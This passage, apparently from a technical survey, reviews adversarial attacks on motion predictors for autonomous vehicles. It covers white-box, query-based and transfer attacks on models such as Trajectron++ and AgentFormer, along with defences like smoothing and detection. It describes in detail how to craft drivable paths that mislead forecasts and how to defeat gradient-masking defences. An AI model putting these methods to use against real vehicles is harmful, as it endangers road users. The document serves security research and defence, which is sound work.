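Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) on 100 randomly chosen scenes from each of Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes. With perturbations limited to 1 m, the white-box attack raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 167% and the final displacement error (FDE) by 150% on average. In 62% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 m, or half the width of a lane.

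Results varied widely around these averages. The ADE of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape rose from 1.31 m to 7.11 m, while that of FQA on NGSIM rose only from 5.44 m to 7.05 m. On both datasets, Trajectron++ was more accurate than FQA in normal traffic but less accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA, like the toy predictor, relies mainly on the last two positions, so shifts elsewhere in the path have little effect. Trajectron++ also uses the vehicle's dynamics, which a shift in any position can alter. Adding a map reduced the ADE of Trajectron++ under attack on nuScenes from 8.73 m to 6.81 m.

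Much smaller shifts still worked. On Apolloscape, a budget of 0.2 m raised ADE by 86%, compared with 239% for 1 m, and 27% of attacks still caused a deviation of more than half a lane. A fifth of the budget thus produced more than a third of the increase in ADE, perhaps because the limits on speed and acceleration already prevent the attacker from making full use of 1 m.

Misleading a car for several seconds is harder than misleading it once. The predictor makes a new forecast every half-second, and the latest position used in one forecast becomes the previous position in the next. In the toy case, a 0.2 m shift to the left therefore pushes one forecast 1.4 m left and the next 1.2 m right. An attacker who wants six successive forecasts to err to the left can shift them by at most 0.6 m on average. If errors in either direction are acceptable, the attacker can weave from side to side and make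 every forecast wrong by 2.6 m, alternating between left and right.

On Apolloscape, requiring one path to mislead every forecast for 3 seconds reduced the increase in ADE from 239% to 142%. The average sideways deviation in a chosen direction fell proportionally more, from 2.49 m to 0.95 m, and the share of attacks with a deviation of more than half a lane fell from 54% to 22%. ADE therefore makes a sustained attack look more effective than it would be for someone trying to fake a lane change.

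The attacker in these tests knows the other vehicles' future paths. In the test described earlier, an attacker who had to forecast those paths still raised the ADE to 6.82 m. Zhang and colleagues also removed half or all of the other vehicles from the Apolloscape scenes and saw no clear change in the error under attack, which also suggests that the adversarial vehicle's own path matters most.

### Changing the controls instead of the positions

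Zhang and colleagues set their physical limits at the mean of each quantity in the recordings, plus or minus three standard deviations. On Apolloscape, this allowed forward acceleration and braking of up to 9.9 m/s², almost four times the limit on nuScenes. Cao and colleagues objected that such statistics are too coarse. Positions half a second apart don't show how a car steered in between, so a path can pass the check even though no car could drive it.

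Their attack, AdvDO, changes the driver's controls instead. It first fits a finely spaced, drivable path to the recorded positions and describes it as a sequence of accelerations $a$ and curvatures $\kappa$, where curvature measures how sharply the car turns. A simple model of a car converts these controls back into motion:

$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \quad \theta' = \theta + v\kappa\,\Delta t, \quad x' = x + v\cos\theta\,\Delta t, \quad y' = y + v\sin\theta\,\Delta t .$$

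Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the heading, $(x,y)$ the position and $\Delta t$ a short time step, and a prime marks the value one step later. PGD adjusts $a$ and $\kappa$ within the limits of real vehicles, using gradients computed by the chain rule from the forecast back through these equations. Extra terms in the loss discourage collisions and large departures from the recorded path.

Every control affects all later positions, so the car can't jump from side to side. For example, at 10 m/s, half a second of steering with a curvature of 0.01 per metre turns the car by about 3°. It then moves sideways at 0.5 m/s until the driver steers back.

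Cao and colleagues compared the methods on 150 nuScenes scenes. They attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, a newer predictor in which one vehicle's past can directly affect another's forecast. They also corrected the earlier method by giving it limits for real vehicles and restricting curvature directly.

| Attack | ADE, AgentFormer with map | ADE, Trajectron++ with map | Paths that break the curvature limit |
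|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 1.88 m | 0% |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 2.34 m | 2.53 m | 10–12% |
| The same method with corrected limits | 1.88 m | 1.93 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, with the car's latest state held fixed | 2.23 m | 2.48 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, with the car's first state held fixed | 3.39 m | 3.20 m | 0% |

Every attacker in the table has the same model parameters, yet correcting the physical limits removed about 90% of the extra error that the earlier method had caused. Assumptions about what an attacker can do may therefore matter as much as assumptions about what it knows. Zhang and colleagues' gradient-free attack, covered in the next section, also suggests this, because it did about as much harm as their white-box attack.

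A real car could exceed the 1.88 m figure, however, since AdvDO's paths also obey the limits and reach 3.39 m. Only about a tenth of the original paths broke the curvature limit, so the earlier method probably collapsed largely because its search failed. Whenever a path breaks a limit, that method scales down the whole perturbation, so a single illegal swerve also shrinks the legal shifts elsewhere in the path.

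Cao and colleagues also showed five licensed drivers 50 of AdvDO's paths. On average, the drivers judged that 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules. When the attack targeted the forecasts for other vehicles, AgentFormer's ADE rose only to 2.03 m.

### Choosing the wrong forecast

An attacker who maximises ADE has no control over where the wrong forecast goes. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, let the attacker choose a target path with positions $y_m$ and then minimise

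$$J = \sum_m w_m \lVert p_m - y_m\rVert ,$$

where $p_m$ is the predicted position and the weights $w_m$ add up to 1. The weights grow towards the end of the forecast, because an attacker may care more about where the car seems to end up than about how it gets there.

Tan and colleagues tested their attack, TA4TP, on GRIP++ and Trajectron++, using 100 scenes from each of nuScenes and Apolloscape. The target paths were 0.94 to 2.70 m from the true paths on average, and the attack brought the forecasts to within 0.03 to 0.28 m of the targets. It worked less well for aggressive targets, such as a speed far above the car's current one. Tan and colleagues took their physical limits from Zhang and colleagues, so the doubts about drivability apply here too. Tan and colleagues list drivable paths as future work.

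Computing one path took 13 seconds to almost 3 minutes, which is too slow for an attacker in moving traffic. With 10 rounds instead of 100, it took 4 to 39 seconds and left the forecasts 0.08 to 0.36 m from their targets. Tan and colleagues suggest an attacker could prepare a library of paths in advance.

They also tested whether the attack needs perfect driving, by moving each position at random by up to 2% of the distance between positions. For a car at 10 m/s on nuScenes, this is 10 cm. The forecasts stayed within 0.10 to 0.51 m of the targets. The same noise on ordinary paths didn't steer the forecasts towards any target, but it raised Trajectron++'s error on nuScenes from 0.45 m to 3.71 m. Random noise alone can evidently make some models much less accurate. Using the gradient here also let the attacker control the forecast's direction.

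### Smoother paths

Yin and colleagues designed SA-Attack to make the adversarial vehicle less conspicuous. It first runs PGD from 20 random starting points with a 1 m budget but no limits on acceleration, which produces a jagged path that the model is sensitive to. It then simulates a driver who follows that path by steering towards a point about two seconds ahead, with a limit on how fast the steering can change. The path ends at the first position of the recorded future, so the car rejoins its original route smoothly.

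Maximum accelerations in SA-Attack's paths stayed within 1.8 m/s², while about 10% of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' method exceeded 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues take as the usual limit for an ordinary car. SA-Attack still raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82%. However, its simulated driver travels at the average speed for the scene, so a car that was braking in the recording may appear to hold a steady speed. Some of the extra error may come from this change of speed rather than the steering.

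Comparing such percentages between papers is risky. Trajectron++ without a map had an ordinary ADE on nuScenes of 5.31 m for Zhang and colleagues, 3.84 m for Yin and colleagues, 2.10 m for Cao and colleagues and 0.45 m for Tan and colleagues. Each group trained its own copy of the model and chose its own scenes. An extra metre of error would be a rise of 19% for the first group and 222% for the last. The averaging method also matters. The 120% for SA-Attack compares total errors over five combinations of model and dataset, whereas averaging the five separate percentages gives 159%.

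### Changing the future as well as the past

Apart from TA4TP, these attacks score the altered forecast against the recorded future, which the car may no longer be able to reach. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) therefore adjusted the controls for the future path too, and kept that path within 0.9 m of the recorded route. They attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people drove in a simulator. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of movement and forecast the next 1.2 seconds.

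| Attack that maximises ADE | ADE | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Shifts positions freely | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Changes the controls | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Changes the controls and restricts the future path | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

No car can drive the paths in the second and third rows, because their acceleration averages about five times that of gravity. This is partly because the positions are only 0.1 s apart. At that interval, moving a single position sideways by 0.2 m implies an acceleration of 40 m/s², compared with 1.6 m/s² when positions are 0.5 s apart. The physical limits in the third row were too loose to prevent this, because they came from a dataset that includes several collisions with extreme accelerations.

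When the car had to be able to complete its recorded turn, the attack added only 13 cm to the error. An attack with the same restrictions that aimed to maximise FDE produced an ADE of 0.58 m, more than twice the ADE produced by the attack that aimed to maximise ADE. PGD had therefore missed a considerably more harmful path, and the 13 cm increase is not the worst case.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues also introduced a "false negative collision" attack, in which the adversarial vehicle heads for the victim while the forecast still looks normal. With altered controls, 72% of the paths led to a collision, yet ADE was 0.12 m, about the same as without an attack, so a low prediction error doesn't guarantee safety. But the past paths differed from the originals by at most 7 cm on average, so most of the danger came from what the driver did after the forecast, and a driver needs no knowledge of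 the model to behave normally and then swerve.

### Tests on newer predictors

The models in the early experiments are now old. GRIP++ dates from 2019 and Trajectron++ from 2020, and their results say little about how much error an attacker could cause in a current system. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, ran the drivable attack on Trajectron++ and on ADAPT, a predictor from 2023. They used the simulator turns and rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. Without any defence, the ADE was as follows:

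| Predictor and dataset | No attack | 0.25 m budget | 0.5 m budget | 1 m budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulator turns | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 0.84 m | 2.06 m |
| ADAPT, simulator turns | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.26 m | 2.95 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 5.56 m | 6.34 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.65 m | 0.75 m |

On the roundabouts, a budget of 0.25 m multiplied Trajectron++'s error by more than 40 but raised ADAPT's by only about a fifth. On the simulator turns, ADAPT had the larger error at every budget. The attacker's knowledge was the same throughout, so neither white-box access nor the size of the budget is enough to predict the damage. The results also show that an attack can be strong even under realistic limits on driving.

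Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) built attacks on positions and on controls into *STEP*, a benchmark whose library includes newer predictors such as Wayformer and MTR. They report that current models are vulnerable both to unfamiliar traffic and to adversarial vehicles. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) covers models closer to the state of the art, but it examines noise in sensors and in radio messages between vehicles. Its models include DeMo, DeMo++ and QCNet, which ranked 6th, 8th and 13th on the public leaderboard for Argoverse 2, another large traffic dataset. None of the gradient attacks described here targets those three models.

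*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used live data from an Audi Q8 driving through three junctions. The models forecast the Audi's own path from 97 numbers that describe its motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. A single gradient step raised FDE from under 0.1 m to between 1.9 and 3.0 m. PGD, with ten smaller steps within the same budget, raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 m.

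The attack could change each of the 97 numbers by 0.05, whatever its unit. A position could therefore shift by 5 cm, and the code for an object's type could also change by 0.05. Another driver couldn't make such changes by steering, so the attacker would need access to the car's software. The forecasts did not affect how the Audi drove.

### What a replayed recording leaves out

In a replayed recording, the victim and the other traffic don't react to the attack. If a real victim braked after the first false forecast, its distance to the adversarial vehicle would change, and so would the other traffic. The attacker would have computed the rest of the path assuming that the victim carried on as before. This especially affects the 3-second attacks, which need several forecasts in a row to go wrong. Drivers behind a weaving car might also slow down or keep their distance, which would remove the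 traffic that makes sudden braking dangerous.

Nobody drives the altered paths in these experiments either. The random noise that Tan and colleagues added accounts for small independent errors at each position, but a driver who turns too late will be off the planned line for several positions in a row. Writing the altered positions into the predictor's input also bypasses the victim's tracker, which might smooth away a 20 cm weave or add equally large errors.

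## Experiments that use only the model's outputs or a substitute model

An attacker who lacks the parameters can't run the chain rule through a predictor, but can still observe how its forecasts change. For the toy predictor of the previous section, which computes $p_6 = 7x_0 - 6x_{-1}$, three queries are enough to recover both sensitivities (leftward shifts are positive):

| Query | Shift of previous position | Shift of latest position | Forecast |
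|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 0 m | 0.1 m | 0.7 m |
| 3 | 0.1 m | 0 m | −0.6 m |

Dividing each change in the forecast by 0.1 m gives 7 and −6, the same gradient that a white-box attacker gets from the parameters. The attacker can then apply the most harmful shifts within a 0.2 m budget and cause the same 2.6 m error. Three queries give the exact gradient only because the toy predictor is linear. Against a neural network, the attacker would need new queries after every step. On Apolloscape, where predictors take six past positions, that means 13 queries per step, or 1,300 for 100 rounds of PGD.

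Researchers who attack motion predictors without access to their parameters have mostly used gradient-free search or gradients from a substitute model.

### Search guided by numerical outputs

Zhang and colleagues built a black-box version of their attack for predictors that contain steps without a gradient. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate solutions search together. Each candidate, or particle, is one complete set of shifts for the adversarial vehicle's past positions. In every round, the attacker runs the predictor once for each particle, notes the error and then moves the particle:

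$$v_{\text{new}} = w\,v + c_1 r_1 (b-\delta) + c_2 r_2 (g-\delta), \qquad \delta_{\text{new}} = \delta + v_{\text{new}} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the particle's current set of shifts, $v$ its last movement, $b$ the most harmful set that this particle has tried and $g$ the most harmful set that any particle has tried. Both $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. With $w=1$, $c_1=0.5$ and $c_2=0.3$, each particle keeps its previous movement and also drifts towards $b$ and $g$. With ten particles and up to 100 rounds, the attack makes up to about 1,000 queries per scene.

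In the toy case, a particle that shifts both positions 0.10 m to the left causes an error of 0.1 m, because the two effects nearly cancel. Another particle shifts the previous position 0.10 m right and the latest one 0.05 m left, which causes an error of 0.95 m. If the first particle moves a fifth of the way towards the second, its error rises to 0.27 m. If it repeats that movement in the next round, the error rises to 0.44 m.

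On Apolloscape, the black-box and white-box attacks did about equally well against all three predictors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space, since the attacker can change only positions on the ground and physical limits rule out many combinations. The white-box attack still made smaller changes overall, because the gradient helped it avoid shifts that didn't increase the error.

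An attack on maps supports the explanation that particle swarms are practical when the attacker has few numbers to choose, as in a vehicle's past path. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the map on the server from which the victim downloads it. Some predictors store the map as a list of points along the lanes, and a particle swarm could find harmful shifts for those points. Other predictors store the map as an image. Zheng and colleagues considered it extremely difficult and slow to search for a separate small change to every pixel, so they restricted the search to a few rectangular patches, each described by five numbers for its position, length, width and rotation.

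Zhang and colleagues' two attacks may have performed equally well because they share a weakness. Both shrink all the shifts whenever a single shift breaks a physical limit, which is probably why the white-box version did so little harm under the limits that Cao and colleagues corrected. The equal results therefore don't show that either attack came close to the worst case.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues write that black-box attacks such as particle swarms can be "slow and unreliable", citing Cao and colleagues, whose remark was about AdvSim, a system that generates dangerous traffic scenes for testing whole driving systems. Searching over dozens of quantities in a full simulation is harder than searching over 12 numbers.

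### Search guided by yes/no answers

DTP-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, uses only whether the error passes a threshold, such as 2 m sideways or an ADE of 7.5 m. PGD and particle swarms look for the largest error within a budget, while DTP-Attack looks for the smallest change that passes the threshold:

1. Try random paths near the recorded one until the answer is yes.
2. Move the path back towards the recorded one for as long as the answer stays yes.
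3. Take a random step that keeps the distance from the recorded path about the same. If the answer turns to no, try a smaller step.
4. Take a step towards the recorded path, and again try a smaller one if the answer turns to no.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the steps become negligible or 1,000 rounds have passed.

Suppose that an attacker wants the toy predictor to err by at least 1.4 m to the left, and starts by shifting only the latest position. Step 2 reduces that shift to 0.20 m, where the error is exactly 1.4 m. In step 3, the attacker also shifts the previous position 0.10 m to the right, which raises the error to 2.0 m. Step 4 can then shrink both shifts by 30%, to 0.14 m for the latest position and 0.07 m for the previous one. This reduces the distance from the original path, measured over both positions together, from 0.20 m to 0.157 m. The smallest distance that works is 0.152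 m, so one round achieves most of the possible reduction without the attacker needing the numerical value of any error.

Li and colleagues tested DTP-Attack against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape, with a stated limit of 1,000 queries per scene. When the goal was to fake a manoeuvre, such as a turn or sudden braking, the attack succeeded in 76 to 81% of cases against predictors without a map and in 41% against Trajectron++ with a map. When the goal was to increase the average displacement error (ADE), it rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value.

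These multiples depend heavily on the thresholds. On Apolloscape, the ADE of Trajectron++ was 1.00 m without an attack, and the threshold was 3.5 m, so any successful attack had to multiply the average error by about 3.5. For the other combinations without a map, the thresholds alone imply multiples of 1.7 to 2.1. The search is not designed to push the error much past the threshold, because it ranks a smaller change above a larger error.

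For Trajectron++ with a map, the ADE under attack averaged 4.05 m, although the stated threshold for nuScenes was 7.5 m. With that average, at most 54% of the errors can exceed 7.5 m, so either the search failed in at least 46% of the scenes or Li and colleagues used a lower threshold for this model.

The size of the changes is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report changes below 0.45 m, but they measure them by mean squared error. If they didn't take the square root, a value of 0.45 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.67 m, and single positions may have moved further. During the search, DTP-Attack doesn't limit acceleration or how far each position can move (to 1 m, for example). Li and colleagues argue that a path close to the original will be drivable, and they check the result against a vehicle model afterwards. Even with the map, the average sideways error reached 2 m. If that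 average includes the failed attacks, many of them probably produced the desired forecast, but with a path that no car could drive.

Most of the reduction in error comes early. In one example on Apolloscape, the mean squared error was 9.48 for the first random path, 1.20 after 24 queries and 0.29 after 2,007 queries. The 2,007 queries are about twice the stated budget, perhaps because the program limits rounds rather than queries, and each round needs at least two queries. In tests with different thresholds, the large reductions came within about 300 queries.

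Trajectron++ was also harder to mislead when it used a map in Zhang and colleagues' white-box tests. A driver can't change the lanes, so a predictor that relies partly on them relies less on the driver's path. But this protection depends on the map being genuine. By altering only the map, Zheng and colleagues raised the errors of four predictors by 29 to 110%, though their attacker needs access to a map server rather than a car.

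Li and colleagues compared DTP-Attack only with two other black-box methods, Zhang and colleagues' particle swarm and a simple attack from image research, and it did better than both. They first ran DTP-Attack to find how large the changes needed to be, then made the other two search within the same bounds. The other methods were therefore tested within limits that DTP-Attack was already known to meet. Suya and colleagues found that several claims of superiority in image research did not hold once the older attack had the same resources as the new one.

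Anyone who has the numerical forecasts can derive the yes/no answers from them and run DTP-Attack too, so the result also can't mean that yes/no answers are more useful than numerical ones. Any advantage DTP-Attack has must come from a better search method.

### What a query assumes

DTP-Attack relies on yes/no answers that a passing driver couldn't get. Li and colleagues' program computes them from the predicted path, which stays inside the victim's computer, and the recorded future, which doesn't exist yet while the cars are still driving. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their conditions as typical of real attacks, because the attacker needs no gradient and no knowledge of the model's design.

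The experiments also replay the same moment for every query, keeping the other vehicles, the map and the victim fixed and changing only the adversarial vehicle's path. On a real road, an attacker gets one attempt before the scene changes. Six positions half a second apart span 2.5 seconds, so driving 1,000 versions of the path one after another would take about 42 minutes, even if the traffic could be reset each time. In the Apolloscape example, the first version would also typically have been 3 m from the normal path.

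Query attacks make more sense as preparation. Zhang and colleagues state that their black-box attacker needs access to the interface of the victim's prediction model, which accepts inputs and returns forecasts. An attacker with a working copy of the predictor could query it for as long as necessary, choose a path and drive it later. This attacker also has to supply the rest of the predictor's input, including the other vehicles' paths and any map. A "black-box" attacker therefore lacks the model's parameters but may have almost everything else.

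An attacker without a copy is in the position that Suya and colleagues call no interactive access. Their example is a malware author who can't test a program against the victim's scanner before sending it. They consider this the hardest setting because the attacker can't correct anything after a failure. Rate limits, cost or the risk of suspicion may still restrict an attacker who can make queries to a small number of them.

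An outsider can get some information from the victim's movements. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, showed in simulation how an attacker might use this information against drone route planners. One drone tries to reach a goal while a second, the attacker, gets in its way. The attacker measures how sharply the target turns, because a sharp turn suggests that the planner cannot easily find a good route. It then fits a statistical model of how the turn depends on the attacker's position and moves to where the model predicts the largest turn. For speed, the experiments used a simpler rule that extends the target's latest change of direction half a planning cycle ahead.

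This was enough to make planners take longer or fail. The attacker still had a full map and knew the target's exact state, but didn't need any output from inside the planner. An attacker targeting a motion predictor would learn less from the victim's braking or steering than from the yes/no answer DTP-Attack uses, because a car may brake for many reasons, and a wrong forecast that doesn't affect the victim's path gives the attacker no signal.

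### Transfer from a substitute model

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target model, but it works only if the substitute and the target make similar mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between every pair of their three models on Apolloscape, and 90.25% of the transferred paths increased the target's error. Random shifts might also have increased the error in many cases, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare their transferred paths with randomly shifted ones. Tan and colleagues found that small random noise made Trajectron++ much less accurate on nuScenes.

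To measure how well an attack transfers, Zhang and colleagues divide the error on the target by the error on the substitute, then average this ratio over ADE, FDE and four directional errors. The scores depended mainly on the target, at 61% and 65% against FQA, 40% and 43% against GRIP++, and only about 16% against Trajectron++. They suggest that attacks transfer less well to Trajectron++ because it uses more features of a path, which attacks on simpler models don't fully exploit.

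The ratio includes the target's error without any attack. Going by the published averages, shifts with no effect would still have scored about 7% against Trajectron++ and 11% against FQA, so the transferred attacks kept even less of their strength against Trajectron++ than the 16% suggests. The particle swarm, which could query Trajectron++ directly, did about as well as the white-box attack. For this predictor, being able to query the model for its numerical outputs mattered much more than also having its parameters.

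Cao and colleagues reported much higher transfer rates, of at least 77%, between models with the same backbone, meaning the versions of AgentFormer or Trajectron++ with and without a map. They measure transfer differently, dividing the increase in error on the target by the increase on the substitute. Suppose both models normally have an error of 2 m, and an attack raises it to 6 m on the substitute and 3 m on the target. Zhang and colleagues' method gives 50% for that measure of error, while Cao and colleagues' gives 25%. The similarity of the models can explain the higher rates, but the difference in definition can't, because it would lower them.

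Cao and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks on unseen models are feasible in the real world. In the 77% case, however, the attacker has a model with nearly the same design as the victim's, trained on the same dataset. This is closer to a grey-box attack than to an attack by someone who knows nothing about the model. Their attacks also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++, but both models were trained on nuScenes.

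Image research suggests that this shared training matters. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, trained 72 classifiers on pictures from either Bing or Google, using three designs and four balances between the two classes. They then ran about 13,000 tests in which the attacker's model and the victim's matched or differed in these respects. Attacks were noticeably weaker when the data source or class balance differed, and often almost failed when the design differed. In those cases, a crude change such as covering part of the picture with a black square sometimes worked better than a calculated one. A car manufacturer may use its own recordings and design, so tests of transfer between public predictors that share a dataset probably overstate what an outsider could achieve. None of the motion-prediction studies described here includes an equivalent experiment.

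The results are less clear for newer predictors. For the *STEP* benchmark, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues computed drivable attacks on three models and applied each attack to four models. The table gives the errors on German roundabouts with a 1 m budget, for models trained only on roundabouts. Each error is the ADE of the best of six predicted paths.

| Target | No attack | Attack computed on the target | Attacks computed on other models |
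|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 2.32 m | 1.79–1.83 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.49 m | 14.49 m |
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.23 m | 10.16–10.31 m |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | No gradient available | 12.52–12.66 m |

Transferred attacks barely affected ADAPT, and with smaller budgets, some made it slightly more accurate. Against AutoBot and Wayformer, they did as much harm as attacks computed on those models directly. The group concludes that an attacker may not need access to the victim's model if a model trained on similar data is available.

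The results for AutoBot and Wayformer are so uniform that the calculated shifts may not explain them. If the exact direction of the shifts mattered, an attack computed on Wayformer should harm Wayformer more than one computed on ADAPT, and a 1 m budget should do more harm than 0.25 m. Neither the choice of model nor the budget changed the errors by more than about 1.5%. The attack program also smooths every path to keep its curvature and acceleration reasonable, and these two models may fail on any path smoothed this way. The published results don't include random shifts or paths that were smoothed but not attacked, either of which would help separate the explanations. If smoothing alone causes the errors, an attacker would need neither the victim's parameters nor a substitute model.

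### The same predictors at different levels of access

Li and colleagues didn't compare DTP-Attack with a white-box attack. Three of them had earlier worked on SA-Attack, however, and the two papers cover the same five combinations of predictor and dataset, with identical ADE before the attack. Yin and colleagues' white-box figures therefore allow a rough comparison:

| Predictor and dataset | No attack | White-box (SA-Attack) | Yes/no answers (DTP-Attack) |
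|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 4.34 m | 7.43 m | 8.27 m |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 1.66 m | 3.93 m | 4.68 m |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 3.84 m | 7.31 m | 8.15 m |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.00 m | 4.28 m | 4.23 m |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 1.99 m | 5.34 m | 4.05 m |

DTP-Attack, which has less information, caused a larger error than SA-Attack in three cases, nearly the same error in one and a smaller error in the last. But the two attacks worked under different conditions. SA-Attack has to produce a path that a simulated driver can follow, while DTP-Attack's search has no such limit. DTP-Attack stops near a threshold and would presumably have caused larger errors with a higher one. The table shows that yes/no answers are enough to cause errors of the same order of magnitude, but not which attack would do more harm under equal conditions.

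Zhang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because both attacks targeted the same models, with the same goals and physical limits. It covers only one dataset and predictors from 2020 or earlier. Within that scope, it is good evidence that hiding the parameters gives little protection against an attacker who can query the predictor and read its forecasts.

### When a gradient attack misses the worst case

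The best white-box attack does at least as much harm as any black-box attack within the same limits, but a particular gradient attack can do less. Suppose the toy predictor rounds its forecast to the centre of the nearest lane, with lanes 3.7 m wide. Small shifts then don't change the forecast, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. However, about 4% of all shifts within the 0.2 m budget push the unrounded forecast more than 1.85 m to the left, and the predictor then reports a lane change. An attacker who tries 100 random shifts has a 99% chance of finding one of these.

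A white-box attacker who noticed the rounding could remove it and compute the gradient of the unrounded forecast. The model's parameters and design provide all the information needed to do this, but the standard algorithm doesn't use it. Defences can cause the same problem by masking gradients, and so can ordinary engineering. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues couldn't run their gradient attack on FJMP because its preprocessing software doesn't pass gradients on. The transferred attacks multiplied FJMP's error by six. It was one of the most fragile models in the study, and a test that relied on gradients alone couldn't have shown this.

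Where PGD starts also affects whether it finds the most harmful path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues start their search from the unaltered path, whereas SA-Attack starts from 20 random ones. Yin and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to physical limits, because a search that has to obey them at every step tends to get stuck. Li and colleagues report the same problem in black-box searches that use numerical outputs, so searching without a gradient doesn't avoid it.

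The harm also depends on which part of the car's path the attack can alter. With the same parameters, Cao and colleagues' attack did much more harm when it held the car's first state fixed than when it held the latest state fixed, so the maximum harm for one set of paths does not establish the maximum for another.

For these reasons, testers of a neural network usually can't confirm that a white-box search found the true maximum, so they can't call its result an upper bound on the harm from less informed attackers. They can get closer to the maximum with little extra effort, because someone with the parameters can also run a particle swarm, DTP-Attack or a transferred attack. The white-box result for each scene should be the largest error that any of these methods produced. Averages for each method, such as those Zhang and colleagues report, can't provide this figure, because two attacks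 with the same average may cause their largest errors in different scenes.

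## Tests and proofs of defences

Researchers have used white-box attacks to expose weak defences of prediction models and to generate training examples for stronger ones. Both uses have produced measurable gains, but the models' error on ordinary inputs has risen by anywhere from zero to more than half. Randomised smoothing, another defence, can provide a mathematical bound that holds regardless of what the attacker knows, though the published bounds are for pedestrians rather than cars.

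### Defences that only hide the gradient

Gradient masking hides harmful inputs from a gradient search without removing them, as rounding the forecast to the nearest lane centre did for the toy predictor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-model defences from one major machine-learning conference, all reported to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, staying within the budget and access that each defence's paper had allowed.

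Their methods were fairly simple. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real system forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. For the toy predictor, this means treating the rounding as having a slope of 1. The gradient is then $(7,-6)$ again, PGD pushes the unrounded forecast to 2.6 m, and the rounded forecast jumps to the next lane. If a defence uses random numbers, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used such an attack to reduce the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

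Another defence converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Its designers combined this encoding with training on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. An attack transferred from a different model had already reduced accuracy to 67%, which should have been a warning, because a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one. Athalye and colleagues then used a smooth approximation of the encoding to reduce accuracy to 30%. Training on attacked images without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

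These failures are a large part of why testers now let the attacker know everything about a defence. The designers had already given their attackers the parameters, but they hadn't used attacks that fitted the defence. Athalye and colleagues want every evaluation to include an adaptive attack, which is one designed after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. For a threat model to be convincing, they think the attacker should at least know the model's design and training algorithm and be able to make queries, which is less than full white-box access. They also reject limits on computing time, because making an attack ten times slower doesn't make the model more robust.

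### Smoothing paths and spotting hostile ones

Zhang and colleagues based their defences on the finding that paths altered by their attacks change acceleration unusually often. They added random shifts to some of the training paths to train the predictor on similar patterns, and smoothed every path before the predictor used it, both during and after training. Smoothing helps for the same reason as estimating velocity over a longer stretch, and it likewise makes the predictor slower to react to real braking.

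The attacker in these tests knows the defence and computes gradients through the smoothing. On Apolloscape, the two measures together reduced the error under attack by 26% on average and raised the normal error by 11%. The attack raised the undefended predictor's ADE by 239%, so if both figures apply to ADE, it still more than doubles the defended predictor's ADE. In the case study where a false lane change made the victim brake at 12 m/s², the defence reduced the braking to 6 m/s², but the forecast still crossed the victim's path.

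Zhang and colleagues also tried smoothing paths only at prediction time, which avoids retraining. Smoothing every path reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%, because the predictor had not been trained on smoothed paths. They therefore added a detector that flags a path when its acceleration varies too much, and smoothed only the flagged paths. This reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the normal error by 6%.

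The detector caught 88% of hostile paths and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. Suppose that one path in a million is hostile:

- Among a million paths, the detector flags the hostile one with a probability of 0.88.
- It also flags about 270,000 of the 999,999 normal paths.
- The chance that a flagged path is hostile is therefore $0.88/270{,}000$, or about 1 in 307,000.

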